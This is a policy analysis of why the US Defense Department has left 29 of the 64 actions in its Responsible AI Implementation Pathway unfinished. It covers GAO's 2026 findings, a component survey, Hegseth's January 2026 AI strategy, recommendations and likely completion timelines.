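The missing charter is harder to excuse. The Pathway called for the council to formalise its role in a charter that the CDAO would approve, but the council still had none when GAO reported in October 2026, more than four years later. A short document listing the council's members, its duties and how often it would meet would have needed no new money. It would have needed some discussion with the components, but the CDAO had final approval.

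GAO warned that without a charter the council "is at risk of lapsing again". If a charter had required the council to meet every quarter, everybody would have known after three months that something was wrong. The council might still not have met, since offices can ignore a charter, especially if no senior official asks why the meetings have stopped.

If the pause lasted ten months and DOD completed no actions in that time, it completed all 35 in the other 36 months, or about one a month. Ten more months at that rate would have added roughly ten actions. That is about a third of the 29 unfinished actions, but most of the 14 by which DOD fell short of its September 2025 target. The pause probably held up fewer actions than this, because the assumption of no progress is extreme and offices could carry on with many tasks without the council.

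### Was the plan already late in 2024?

The pause cannot explain any delay before late 2024, and there was probably some. DOD aimed to finish 36 actions by September 2024, but the April 2026 count showed only 35 finished. It must therefore have missed the target, unless it later reopened some actions or changed how it counted them.

That shortfall could have been as small as one action, in which case DOD completed almost nothing over the next 19 months, and the pause, the staff cuts and the reorganisation would be the likely causes. But if DOD had completed only 25 actions by September 2024, it was already 11 short before the council stopped meeting, and it finished ten more despite the later disruptions. The causes would then lie mostly in the plan's first two years. The CDAO presumably knows when it closed each action, and those dates would show which account is closer to the truth.

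The DoD formed the CDAO by merging four organisations only months before it adopted the Pathway. The DoD Inspector General found that, as of June 2024, more than 60 directives and other official documents still named one of the four as the responsible office. The CDAO's two draft policies would have replaced or cancelled only six of these documents. An official elsewhere in the department who looked up who was in charge of an AI matter could therefore have found an office that no longer existed.

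The CDAO also disagreed with DOD's Chief Information Officer, who is responsible for the department's information systems, about what "digital infrastructure" for AI meant. The CDAO was supposed to create this infrastructure, and both offices worried that their responsibilities overlapped. Such a dispute could plausibly delay the AI test range (2.1.3), which has to connect computing sites that belong to many organisations, though the Inspector General did not examine that action.

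The CDAO's own charter, a separate document from the missing council charter, was overdue. CDAO and administration officials said this was because it needed a lot of coordination and because the administration office, which is outside the CDAO, had too few people to publish policy. Similar problems could have delayed any Pathway action that required formal policy, even if the Responsible AI Division had been fully staffed.

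In September 2024 the CDAO's acting policy deputy asked the Inspector General to say that components might not be adopting AI uniformly because of DOD's "organizationally siloed structure". The Inspector General declined because it had no evidence for that explanation. The explanation is still plausible, which makes it seem odd that within a few months the CDAO stopped convening the group that was supposed to connect the components on Responsible AI.

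### How much of the delay came from the plan itself?

The Pathway set few binding dates, left components to find their own resources and made several offices wait for the CDAO to do its work. These conditions applied from June 2022 and affected every lead office, so they can explain delays before the council's pause and delays in offices that had no connection to the CDAO's vacancies.

Some of the work did have funding. HigherGov, a website that compiles government budget documents, describes a CDAO budget line that covered the Responsible AI Toolkit, templates for data cards and model cards, and an online portal for AI assurance, which means checking that systems work as intended. The toolkit is also one of the products DOD most clearly finished. DOD's components had no similar central funding for their own tasks, and DOD said it needed more money to fully identify its AI workforce.

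A lack of money would explain this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that money held the plan back. A central office can write a toolkit with a small team and a contractor, while identifying AI staff means checking personnel records across the whole department. Identifying staff would probably have taken longer even with a generous budget.

The lack of deadlines explains less than it seems to, because DOD often missed the deadlines it did set. Hicks allowed 150 days for the Pathway, and it took more than a year. The CDAO's charter was still a draft two years after its firm deadline. Michael had 60 days, until mid-October 2025, to deliver an AI strategy, but Hegseth issued the department's new strategy in January 2026. More deadlines in the Pathway would have made delays easier to see, but would not necessarily have prevented them unless a senior official had followed up when a date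 passed.

DOD also knew how the plan worked when it published its yearly targets in April 2024, and it still expected to complete 49 actions by September 2025. Either its planners were too optimistic or conditions got worse after they made the estimate. The staff cuts and the council's pause could both explain why conditions got worse.

These causes probably combined to delay the actions. The plan's design made slow progress likely from the start and made the work easy to set aside for more urgent work. The vacancies and the pause then weakened the one office that many others were waiting for. The realignment came too late to have caused most of the delay by April 2026.

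This account explains some of the unfinished work less well. The CDAO had nearly four years to write a first list of adoption metrics (1.1.3), which, like the council's charter, was a job for a few people over a few weeks.

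## What difference does the gap make to AI systems in use?

The best public evidence about safeguards for particular AI systems comes from GAO's survey of ten DOD components. GAO asked each component about one AI use case between 12 June and 14 August 2025. Bot Mutiny lists the components. They include DOD's five military services, which are the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force. The others are the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses satellite and aerial imagery), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (which works against weapons of mass destruction), Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

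GAO gives automatic target recognition and agentic AI as examples of the ten use cases. Target-recognition software picks out possible targets, such as vehicles, in images or other sensor data. Agentic AI plans and carries out steps towards a goal with little human direction. Testers can run a recognition model on images whose contents they already know. An agent is harder to test because it may take a different route to the same goal each time, so testers have to check its steps as well as the result.

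DOD components answered the survey eight to ten months before the count of 29 unfinished actions, when the Responsible AI Working Council was not meeting or had only just resumed. The survey closed on the day the CDAO moved under Research and Engineering, so the answers do not reflect anything DOD finished that autumn or winter.

### What the components reported

| Subject | Answers about the ten use cases |
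|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine components had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Requirements | Four said no requirements for their case matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Operational risks | Six had identified them; four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |

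The components had done the most on governance, and all ten had taken at least one step there, according to EconoTimes. But the figures include both finished arrangements and ones that had barely begun. At least two of the nine components that had an oversight body, or planned one, had taken no steps on oversight activities. A board that exists in guidance but has no reviews to carry out can do little for the system it oversees.

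The answers on requirements and risks are more worrying because they concern the system itself. Operational risks arise when people use a system, for instance if a unit relies on software that mistakes ambulances for military lorries. An office that has not identified this risk is unlikely to include ambulances in its tests.

Some of these gaps may have been temporary. GAO asked what monitoring a system would receive after deployment, which suggests that some of the ten systems were not yet in use. A team early in development could reasonably have left its list of risks for later.

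The three "don't know" answers are also hard to interpret. The survey respondent may have worked in a headquarters and not known what the programme team had already arranged. Still, if a component's respondent can't say whether anyone will check a system's outputs, an operator who notices a problem may not know whom to tell.

The totals do not show whether the same systems had several gaps. The four cases without matching requirements could be the same four for which nobody had identified risks, and could include the three with uncertain monitoring, which would leave six of the ten with none of these gaps. If the gaps were spread as widely as possible, all ten would have at least one. Gaps confined to a few projects would suggest that those projects were badly managed and needed direct attention, while gaps in all ten would point to a problem with the department's common guidance.

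### Ten cases out of at least 378

The survey covered at most 2.6% of DOD's use cases, since the department had reported 378 by February 2026 and officials thought the true total was higher.

Even a random sample of ten cases would give only a rough estimate for all 378. If four of the ten had no matching requirements, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, or about 46 to 279 cases. GAO did not choose its ten cases at random, so even that range does not apply to them.

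The sample probably makes the department look better than it is. It includes all the military services and several organisations that work heavily with data, which probably have more AI experts than a typical defense agency. Any component that chose its own use case may have picked one it was proud of. However, these components probably also run some of the most demanding systems, where safeguards are hardest to get right.

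A count of use cases also gives each one the same weight, whether it is a tool that a dozen analysts use to sort reports or a targeting aid on which lives depend. If 40% of all use cases lacked matching requirements, the danger would depend mostly on whether that 40% included the targeting aids.

### The obstacles and the actions meant to remove them

Some respondents also described obstacles. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment. The Air Force said its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The table matches these obstacles and the main gaps reported in the survey to the Pathway's actions.

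| Obstacle or gap | Most relevant actions | Is their status known? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools missing from the classified environment | Product Toolkit (3.2.1); components' reports on barriers (1.2.3) | Toolkit probably complete; reports unknown |
| Opaque proprietary models | Standard contract language (3.1.1); intellectual property (3.1.3); vendors' training and documentation (2.2.1) | Unknown |
| No requirements matching the tenets | Joint Staff memorandum (4.1.1); requirements repository (4.2.1); guidance on contracts (4.2.3) | Unknown |
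| Operational risks not identified | Product Toolkit (3.2.1); guidance on when to use it (3.2.2) | Toolkit probably complete; guidance unknown |
| Uncertain monitoring | Guidance on monitoring fielded systems (2.2.3) | Unknown |

Finishing an action would not always remove the obstacle. Johnson (2025), in slides for a talk as DOD's head of Responsible AI, described the Responsible AI Toolkit as a way to document an "assurance case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is fit for its purpose. The CDAO offers the toolkit on a public website, where a team cannot enter details of a classified system. The team could copy the questions and answer them on its own network, but it would lose other benefits, such as an online portal where projects share tools and documents for reuse. Without an equivalent on the classified network, a Marine Corps team may have to build from scratch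 what another service has already made.

Under action 1.2.3, components were supposed to report such missing software starting around December 2022. If the Marine Corps did so in the first round, the CDAO had known about the problem for two and a half years when GAO asked. If nobody reported it, the reporting system failed to identify a fairly basic obstacle.

The Air Force's problem can make test results misleading. If testers do not know which images a company used to train its model, they cannot be sure the test images are new to it. A model usually does better on images it has already seen, so it could pass the test and then perform worse in the field. Full disclosure would help testers choose a fair test, but engineers often cannot explain a particular error even when they have the whole model.

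DOD was working on this before the survey began. According to GAO, in May 2025 the department planned to provide information on its access to AI training data and to set up a steering group on acquisition and contracting practices. It also had a draft guide to help with decisions about AI. By September, Johnson's slides listed "AI Acquisition Resources" among his team's work, though a slide heading is weak evidence that any contract language was finished.

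Under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, DOD now wants models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and treats objectivity as a primary criterion for buying a model. Neither condition requires a company to disclose its training data.

Teams may increasingly face both obstacles at once. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified* (2026) reports that DOD reached agreements in May 2026 with several large technology companies to put their AI on classified networks. If the Responsible AI tools are still missing there, more teams will be using commercial models whose workings they cannot inspect, without the department's standard help in assessing them. The risk depends on how DOD uses the new models, which was unclear, because drafting a routine memo is much less risky than choosing a target.

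DOD said that using several companies would prevent it from becoming dependent on one. It also requires more testing, because test results for one company's model mostly don't apply to another's. The agreements excluded Anthropic, which Hegseth had designated a "supply chain risk" and which was the first company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. A unit that had tested a tool built on an Anthropic model would need to repeat much of that testing if it switched to another company's model.

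### A target-recognition programme with and without the actions

In a hypothetical example of the practical difference, a programme office wants software to find vehicles in drone footage. GAO did not report on this programme, and the numbers are invented.

The office first has to write its requirements. If DOD had finished the requirements repository (4.2.1), the office might find a standard there requiring the software to detect at least 90% of vehicles in each type of terrain, with a limit on false alarms. Action 4.2.2 would supply a matching test method. Without either, the office might ask only for 90% accuracy overall.

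Suppose a company then tests its software on 1,000 vehicles, 900 in open desert and 100 in woodland. The software finds 882 in the desert and 50 in the woodland, or 93.2% overall. It passes the overall requirement but misses half the vehicles in woodland. The standard for each type of terrain would have revealed this before the office bought anything.

The purchasing actions (3.1.1 and 4.2.3) would then help the office get the right to run its own tests. Without them, an office that had never bought AI might accept the company's figure of 93.2% without asking where the company had collected the images.

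The office would have much more help with testing, whatever the status of the remaining actions. In February 2025, DoD published a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development, including testing for unexpected behaviour and whether users' trust in a system matches its performance (DoD, 2025). A DoD (2024) testing manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway, including the fast ones. Some of the CDAO's test frameworks cover how an AI model works with the rest of a system and with its human users.

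Even if these documents call for testing in woodland, the office still needs woods, vehicles and drone flights to do it. The test range in 2.1.3 might help provide them. If the range does not exist, the office has to arrange its own access to test sites, and a team with little time may settle for the desert footage it already has.

If the software were part of an autonomous weapon, the senior officials' review under Directive 3000.09 would be a further check, but the office might not need that review for software that only highlighted vehicles for an analyst.

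Once the software is in service, its weakness in woodland could be hard to notice. Operators can see a false alarm, but they may never learn about a vehicle the software missed, particularly if they have stopped searching the footage themselves. To find missed vehicles, someone has to search a sample of the footage by hand and compare the results with the software's. Action 2.2.3 was meant to establish who does this, and the company's manual under Action 2.2.1 could warn operators about woodland.

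An experienced office might do all of this without the Pathway, and a careless one might ignore DOD's tools, so the missing resources probably matter most to small offices with few AI experts. GAO's survey cannot test this, because its published results cover guidance, risks and plans, not error rates or accidents, and do not link any failure to an unfinished action. DOD could look for such a link by comparing the failure rates of similar systems in programmes that did and did not use the standard requirements and contract terms.

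## Will the remaining actions be finished?

DOD will probably finish some of the 29 actions and let others lapse. There is no public sign that it has withdrawn the Pathway, but in January 2026 Hegseth gave many of the same offices new AI tasks with firmer deadlines. GAO has since made two recommendations that could help with the unfinished work, but neither requires DOD to complete the plan.

### Is the Pathway still in force?

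DOD's most recent department-wide guidance on AI is Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda that DOD issued that day. Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force, by which he meant adding AI to existing procedures and also redesigning work as if current AI had existed when people first planned it.

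The public text of the strategy (Department of War, 2026) does not mention the Pathway, the five ethical principles or the six tenets, so it neither cancels nor reaffirms them. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to make sure that all existing AI policy guidance, presumably including the Pathway, aligns with the strategy. He set no deadline for this, although many of his other orders had deadlines of 30 to 180 days.

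Later documents treat the Pathway as current. The CDAO was still recording progress on the 64 actions in April 2026. In June, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) listed the Pathway among the strategies guiding DOD's adoption of AI. In October, GAO used the present tense to describe how the Pathway divides work between the CDAO and the components. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires AI in those weapons to be consistent with the Pathway, so cancelling it would require DOD to amend the directive.

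The Pathway therefore appears to be in force, though that is little indication of how much work anyone is doing on it. The CDAO also has an older reason to review the plan, because in 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the CDAO go through existing guidance and decide what to remove or incorporate into DoD's AI policy. A single review could satisfy both that recommendation and Hegseth's order, and the CDAO could then keep, rewrite or cancel the Pathway.

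### Two meanings of Responsible AI

Hegseth's strategy has a short passage "clarifying" Responsible AI, under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism". It requires the models DOD uses to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and of usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is a vendor's rules about what customers may do with its model.

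The CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April 2026, to establish benchmarks for objectivity. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract through which DOD buys AI services.

The table compares the older meaning of Responsible AI with the new one. In the last column, only the entries for main concern, bias, and limits on use come from Hegseth's passage about Responsible AI. The rest come from elsewhere in the strategy.

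| Subject | Ethical principles and Pathway | January 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | How DOD designs, tests and uses AI | Which models DOD buys and on what terms |
| Bias | Minimise unintended bias | Avoid models whose ideological tuning makes answers less truthful |
| Limits on use | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Remove vendors' limits on lawful military uses |
| Testing | Test within those uses for as long as the system is in service | Remove obstacles in testing and certification that slow fielding |
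| Documentation | Let personnel understand the system and others audit its methods and data | Document interfaces so that other companies can connect or replace parts |
| Human responsibility | Personnel exercise judgment and answer for how they use AI | One accountable leader for each of seven priority projects |
| Shutting a system down | Someone must be able to disengage or deactivate it | Not covered |
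| Measures of success | Adoption of Responsible AI | Speed of deployment, amount of use and effect on missions |

DOD can follow both versions in most cases, because a contract for "any lawful use" stops a company from forbidding a use but leaves DOD free to set its own limits. For example, a unit could buy vehicle-recognition software on those terms and allow its use only in desert until testers had tried it in woodland.

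The two versions also differ on bias. A benchmark for truthful answers to users' questions may reveal political slant in a chatbot, but would not show that recognition software misses vehicle types that were rare in its training images. A model could meet the new condition and still have the kind of unintended bias the 2020 principles were meant to reduce.

The most serious conflict is over time for testing. Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for DOD to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. If a programme office needed six weeks to test a model and the vendor released a new version every month, each version would be out of date before the tests ended. The office could automate its tests or concentrate on what had changed, and either would make the Pathway's testing toolkit (2.1.2) more useful. The office could also accept less evidence. The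 order is to make quick deployment possible, so a commander might still choose to wait.

Removing vendors' limits also makes DOD's own safeguards more important. A company's ban on a risky use offers some protection even where the military's guidance is unfinished. Without such a ban, protection comes from the law and DOD's internal rules. The new wording affected Anthropic, which had a dispute with DOD over limits on the use of its models. On 13 October 2026, the company asked a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the supply chain risk label, Bot Mutiny reported.

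### Would finishing the safeguards slow DOD down?

Michael, who oversees the CDAO, argues that the department has historically deployed too little AI (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). In his strategy, Hegseth blames delays on procedures including data sharing, contracting, hiring, testing, and "authorizations to operate", the formal approvals to run software on DOD's systems.

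This argument has some force. A year-long review may protect users from a faulty model, but it leaves them without a good one for that year, and the version they eventually get may be well behind what the public can buy. The Working Council's missing charter supports the complaint about slow committees.

GAO argues that responsible development helps warfighters adopt AI "quickly and confidently". The DoD Office of Inspector General similarly warned in 2024 that gaps in the CDAO's strategy and policy could prevent the department from getting the full benefits of AI. Neither gave a measurement of how much the safeguards would speed adoption.

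Officials working on AI projects told GAO that better access to expertise on Responsible AI, or to staff who know the guidelines, would help them incorporate AI responsibly, according to NPR. This suggests that some teams wanted more help with the safeguards rather than fewer safeguards. But the officials were talking about using AI responsibly, so their answers do not show that the extra help would save time.

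Others want safeguards whatever their effect on speed. On 22 October 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, called for legislation to protect safety, ethics and DOD's legal obligations as the department develops military AI, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

Hegseth has ordered the CDAO to track how quickly the seven priority projects deploy AI and how much people use AI systems, which could partly settle the question. If a tool reached a unit within 30 days but few people were using it six months later, slow approval could not have been the main obstacle. Heavy use would be harder to interpret, because people may rely on a tool without noticing its errors.

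### How the January orders affect the unfinished actions

The seven priority projects have much closer supervision than the Pathway did. Each has a single leader, had to produce a first demonstration within six months, and reports progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and Michael. Every military department, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to choose at least three follow-on projects. By contrast, most lead offices under the Pathway set their own deadlines, and GAO's review gives no sign that a senior official checked on the 29 unfinished actions every month. An office with few staff will probably put the work its superiors check ahead of those actions.

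Funding decisions may have a similar effect. Hegseth wants future resources to depend mainly on how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. A popular drafting tool could do well on both measures. The repository of requirements (4.2.1) might keep several programmes from buying poor software, but few people would open it in a given month, and its benefits would appear in other offices' projects.

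Michael's office was also to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. Its waivers could weaken even completed actions. Suppose a component had adopted the rule in 2.2.1 that vendors must supply training and documentation before a system enters service. If a vendor's manual was late, a project leader could ask the board to waive the rule, and operators might receive the software without a clear account of where it fails. The board could not waive testing that Congress requires. Some waivers might also be sensible, for instance if two offices required the same test report in different formats.

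Some of Hegseth's orders could help carry out the Pathway. One gave components 60 days to submit plans for hiring and developing AI staff, which overlap with the plans to recruit missing experts in 6.1.5. A component could write one document for both if it covered testers and evaluators as well as people who build AI. Hegseth also ordered programme managers to insist on modular systems with documented interfaces, which supports one aim of 3.1.3, to avoid dependence on a single supplier.

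The acquisition office had a fixed date for adding the standard "any lawful use" clause to AI contracts across the department. The same method would suit the Pathway's model clauses (3.1.1), such as the one that allows the government to run its own tests. If the office was already revising its contract templates, adding a testing clause would have taken little extra work, though vendors might have resisted it or charged more.

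### What GAO recommended

In October 2026, GAO recommended to the Secretary of Defense that the CDAO issue a charter setting out the Working Council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and that it address the Responsible AI Division's workforce needs. DOD agreed with both recommendations in an email. GAO did not mention the 29 unfinished actions in either recommendation, so the department could carry out both without finishing any of them.

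GAO told NPR that DOD had carried out neither recommendation by 22 October. The Pentagon did not respond when NPR asked when it would make the changes. Two days later, EconoTimes reported that GAO had set no completion date and would update the status of the recommendations once it had confirmed any action. DOD's inaction by 22 October means little, because eight days was too short to hire anyone or agree on a charter, but the lack of a timetable is less encouraging.

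A charter could help with work that needs regular contact between offices, though it would not itself complete any of the 64 actions. It could help most with the 15 actions that components lead, such as their metrics for adopting Responsible AI (1.1.4), and the Joint Staff's memorandum on requirements (4.1.1). A charter that only named the members and required four meetings a year would meet much of GAO's request, but the CDAO could get more from it by having the council review the unfinished actions at every meeting and agree on a completion date for each.

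The staffing recommendation directly concerns action 1.1.1, which is to fully staff the CDAO's Responsible AI office. More staff would also help with work that other offices are waiting for, such as the standard curriculum (6.2.1).

GAO asked DOD to address the division's needs, not to fill a set number of posts. The CDAO might borrow staff from its other branches or hire contractors, and GAO could reasonably accept either if the division then had the skills it needed. Even then, action 1.1.1 might remain open. DOD agreed to this recommendation some months after CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies, and it has not explained what, if anything, changed.

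Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for a team this small. The administration requested $58.5 billion for AI-related investments in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. At an assumed $250,000 per person, all ten posts would cost $2.5 million a year, about 0.004% of that request.

### What happened to GAO's 2022 recommendations

DOD accepted all seven recommendations in GAO's March 2022 review of the department's AI strategies, inventory and collaboration, and later satisfied six of them.

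GAO found that DOD's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources they would need or the risks of adopting AI. Three months later, the department adopted the Pathway and left components to identify their own resources for it. GAO's finding seems to have had little effect on the plan, perhaps because it came too late.

The recommendations that DOD satisfied give a rough idea of how long such work takes. DOD issued its common AI terminology after 17 months, a new AI strategy after 20 months and guidance on carrying out that strategy after two years. If the two 2026 recommendations took as long, DOD would satisfy them between March and October 2028. The council's charter is a much smaller job than a department-wide strategy, so DOD could well finish it sooner.

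The seventh recommendation was to finalise guidance and agreements on the roles of the military services and other organisations that collaborate on AI. DOD seemed to have started this work in 2022, when officials told GAO they were already developing the documents. In September 2024, two and a half years later, officials expected to publish the CDAO's charter the following month and then a "capstone directive" setting out the components' roles.

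The charter came out only a month later than expected, but DOD still had not issued the directive when it moved the CDAO in August 2025. The move gave officials a reason to wait, but it does not explain the delay over the previous nine months, when the charter was in place.

This history is a better guide than DOD's prompt agreement in October 2026 to whether the remaining Pathway actions will be finished, particularly those that many organisations have to agree on. The staffing recommendation could run into similar difficulties, because the CDAO no longer has the final say on its own organisation.

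DOD also has many other recommendations to address. It had 1,567 open GAO recommendations in the summer of 2026, of which GAO considered 53 a priority, according to the website Legis1. GAO's previous annual letter had listed 79 priority recommendations. DOD carried out 17 of them in the year or so before the new letter, and another 16 lost their priority status although DOD had not carried them out.

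### What Congress could do

GAO suggested that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out four earlier GAO recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, all still open in May 2026. These are the seventh recommendation from 2022 and the three from GAO's 2023 report on identifying AI staff. The suggestion does not cover the Pathway as a whole. If Congress followed it, the clearest progress would be on action 6.1.1, which covers personnel tracking. It might also help with action 1.1.7, the update to AI governance.

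A law would be stronger than a recommendation because Congress could set a deadline and require DOD to report on progress. The Barrier Removal Board also could not waive the requirement, because it would be statutory. The tenets and the Pathway lack that protection because they are only department policy.

DOD has had similar legal duties before, with mixed results. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022 required it to assess gaps in AI skills, set measures for recruitment and training, and define AI work roles, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two years after Congress passed the act, GAO found that the department still could not fully identify its AI workforce. A new law might work better if it named the responsible office and the steps to complete. An authorization act would not provide the extra money DOD said it needed, because Congress provides money through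 separate appropriations bills.

The authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 was the most obvious place for such a direction, but GAO's report came late for it. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in early June 2026, more than four months before GAO published the report (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by 15 October, the day after GAO's report came out, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version. Congress had not yet settled on a final text, so members could still have added a provision on GAO's recommendations, but the committees had done most of their drafting without the report.

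Congress had some reason to act. In June, the Congressional Research Service had suggested that members ask what resources and authority DOD needed to carry out Responsible AI. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. That friction could make members more willing to give DOD direct orders, although Responsible AI would have to compete for their attention with larger disputes, including one over the Iran war. If the fiscal 2027 act does not include GAO's suggestion, the next regular opportunity will be the fiscal 2028 bill.

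### How long the rest might take

DOD completed 35 actions in the 46 months between June 2022 and April 2026. At that rate, it would finish the other 29 in about 38 months, around June 2029. That date is probably optimistic, since offices tend to finish the easier actions first and may never count some continuing duties as complete.

DOD is most likely to complete the actions that also serve Hegseth's aims. Better test tools would help DOD approve new models quickly, and standard contract wording would save time on each purchase. Work that mainly helps other offices avoid mistakes, such as collecting lessons from past projects (1.2.2), has less support in the January strategy and could easily stay unfinished for years.

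New organisations will add to the work. Bot Mutiny reported that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare. If DOD treats this command as a component, it will need its own Responsible AI lead, metrics and training, even if every existing component already has them.

The CDAO could also change the list of actions when it aligns older guidance with the January strategy. It would have good reason to drop some outdated actions and add others on AI agents, which were not a major concern in 2022. But removing ten unfinished actions without adding any would raise the plan's completion rate from 54.7% to 64.8% even if no more work were done.
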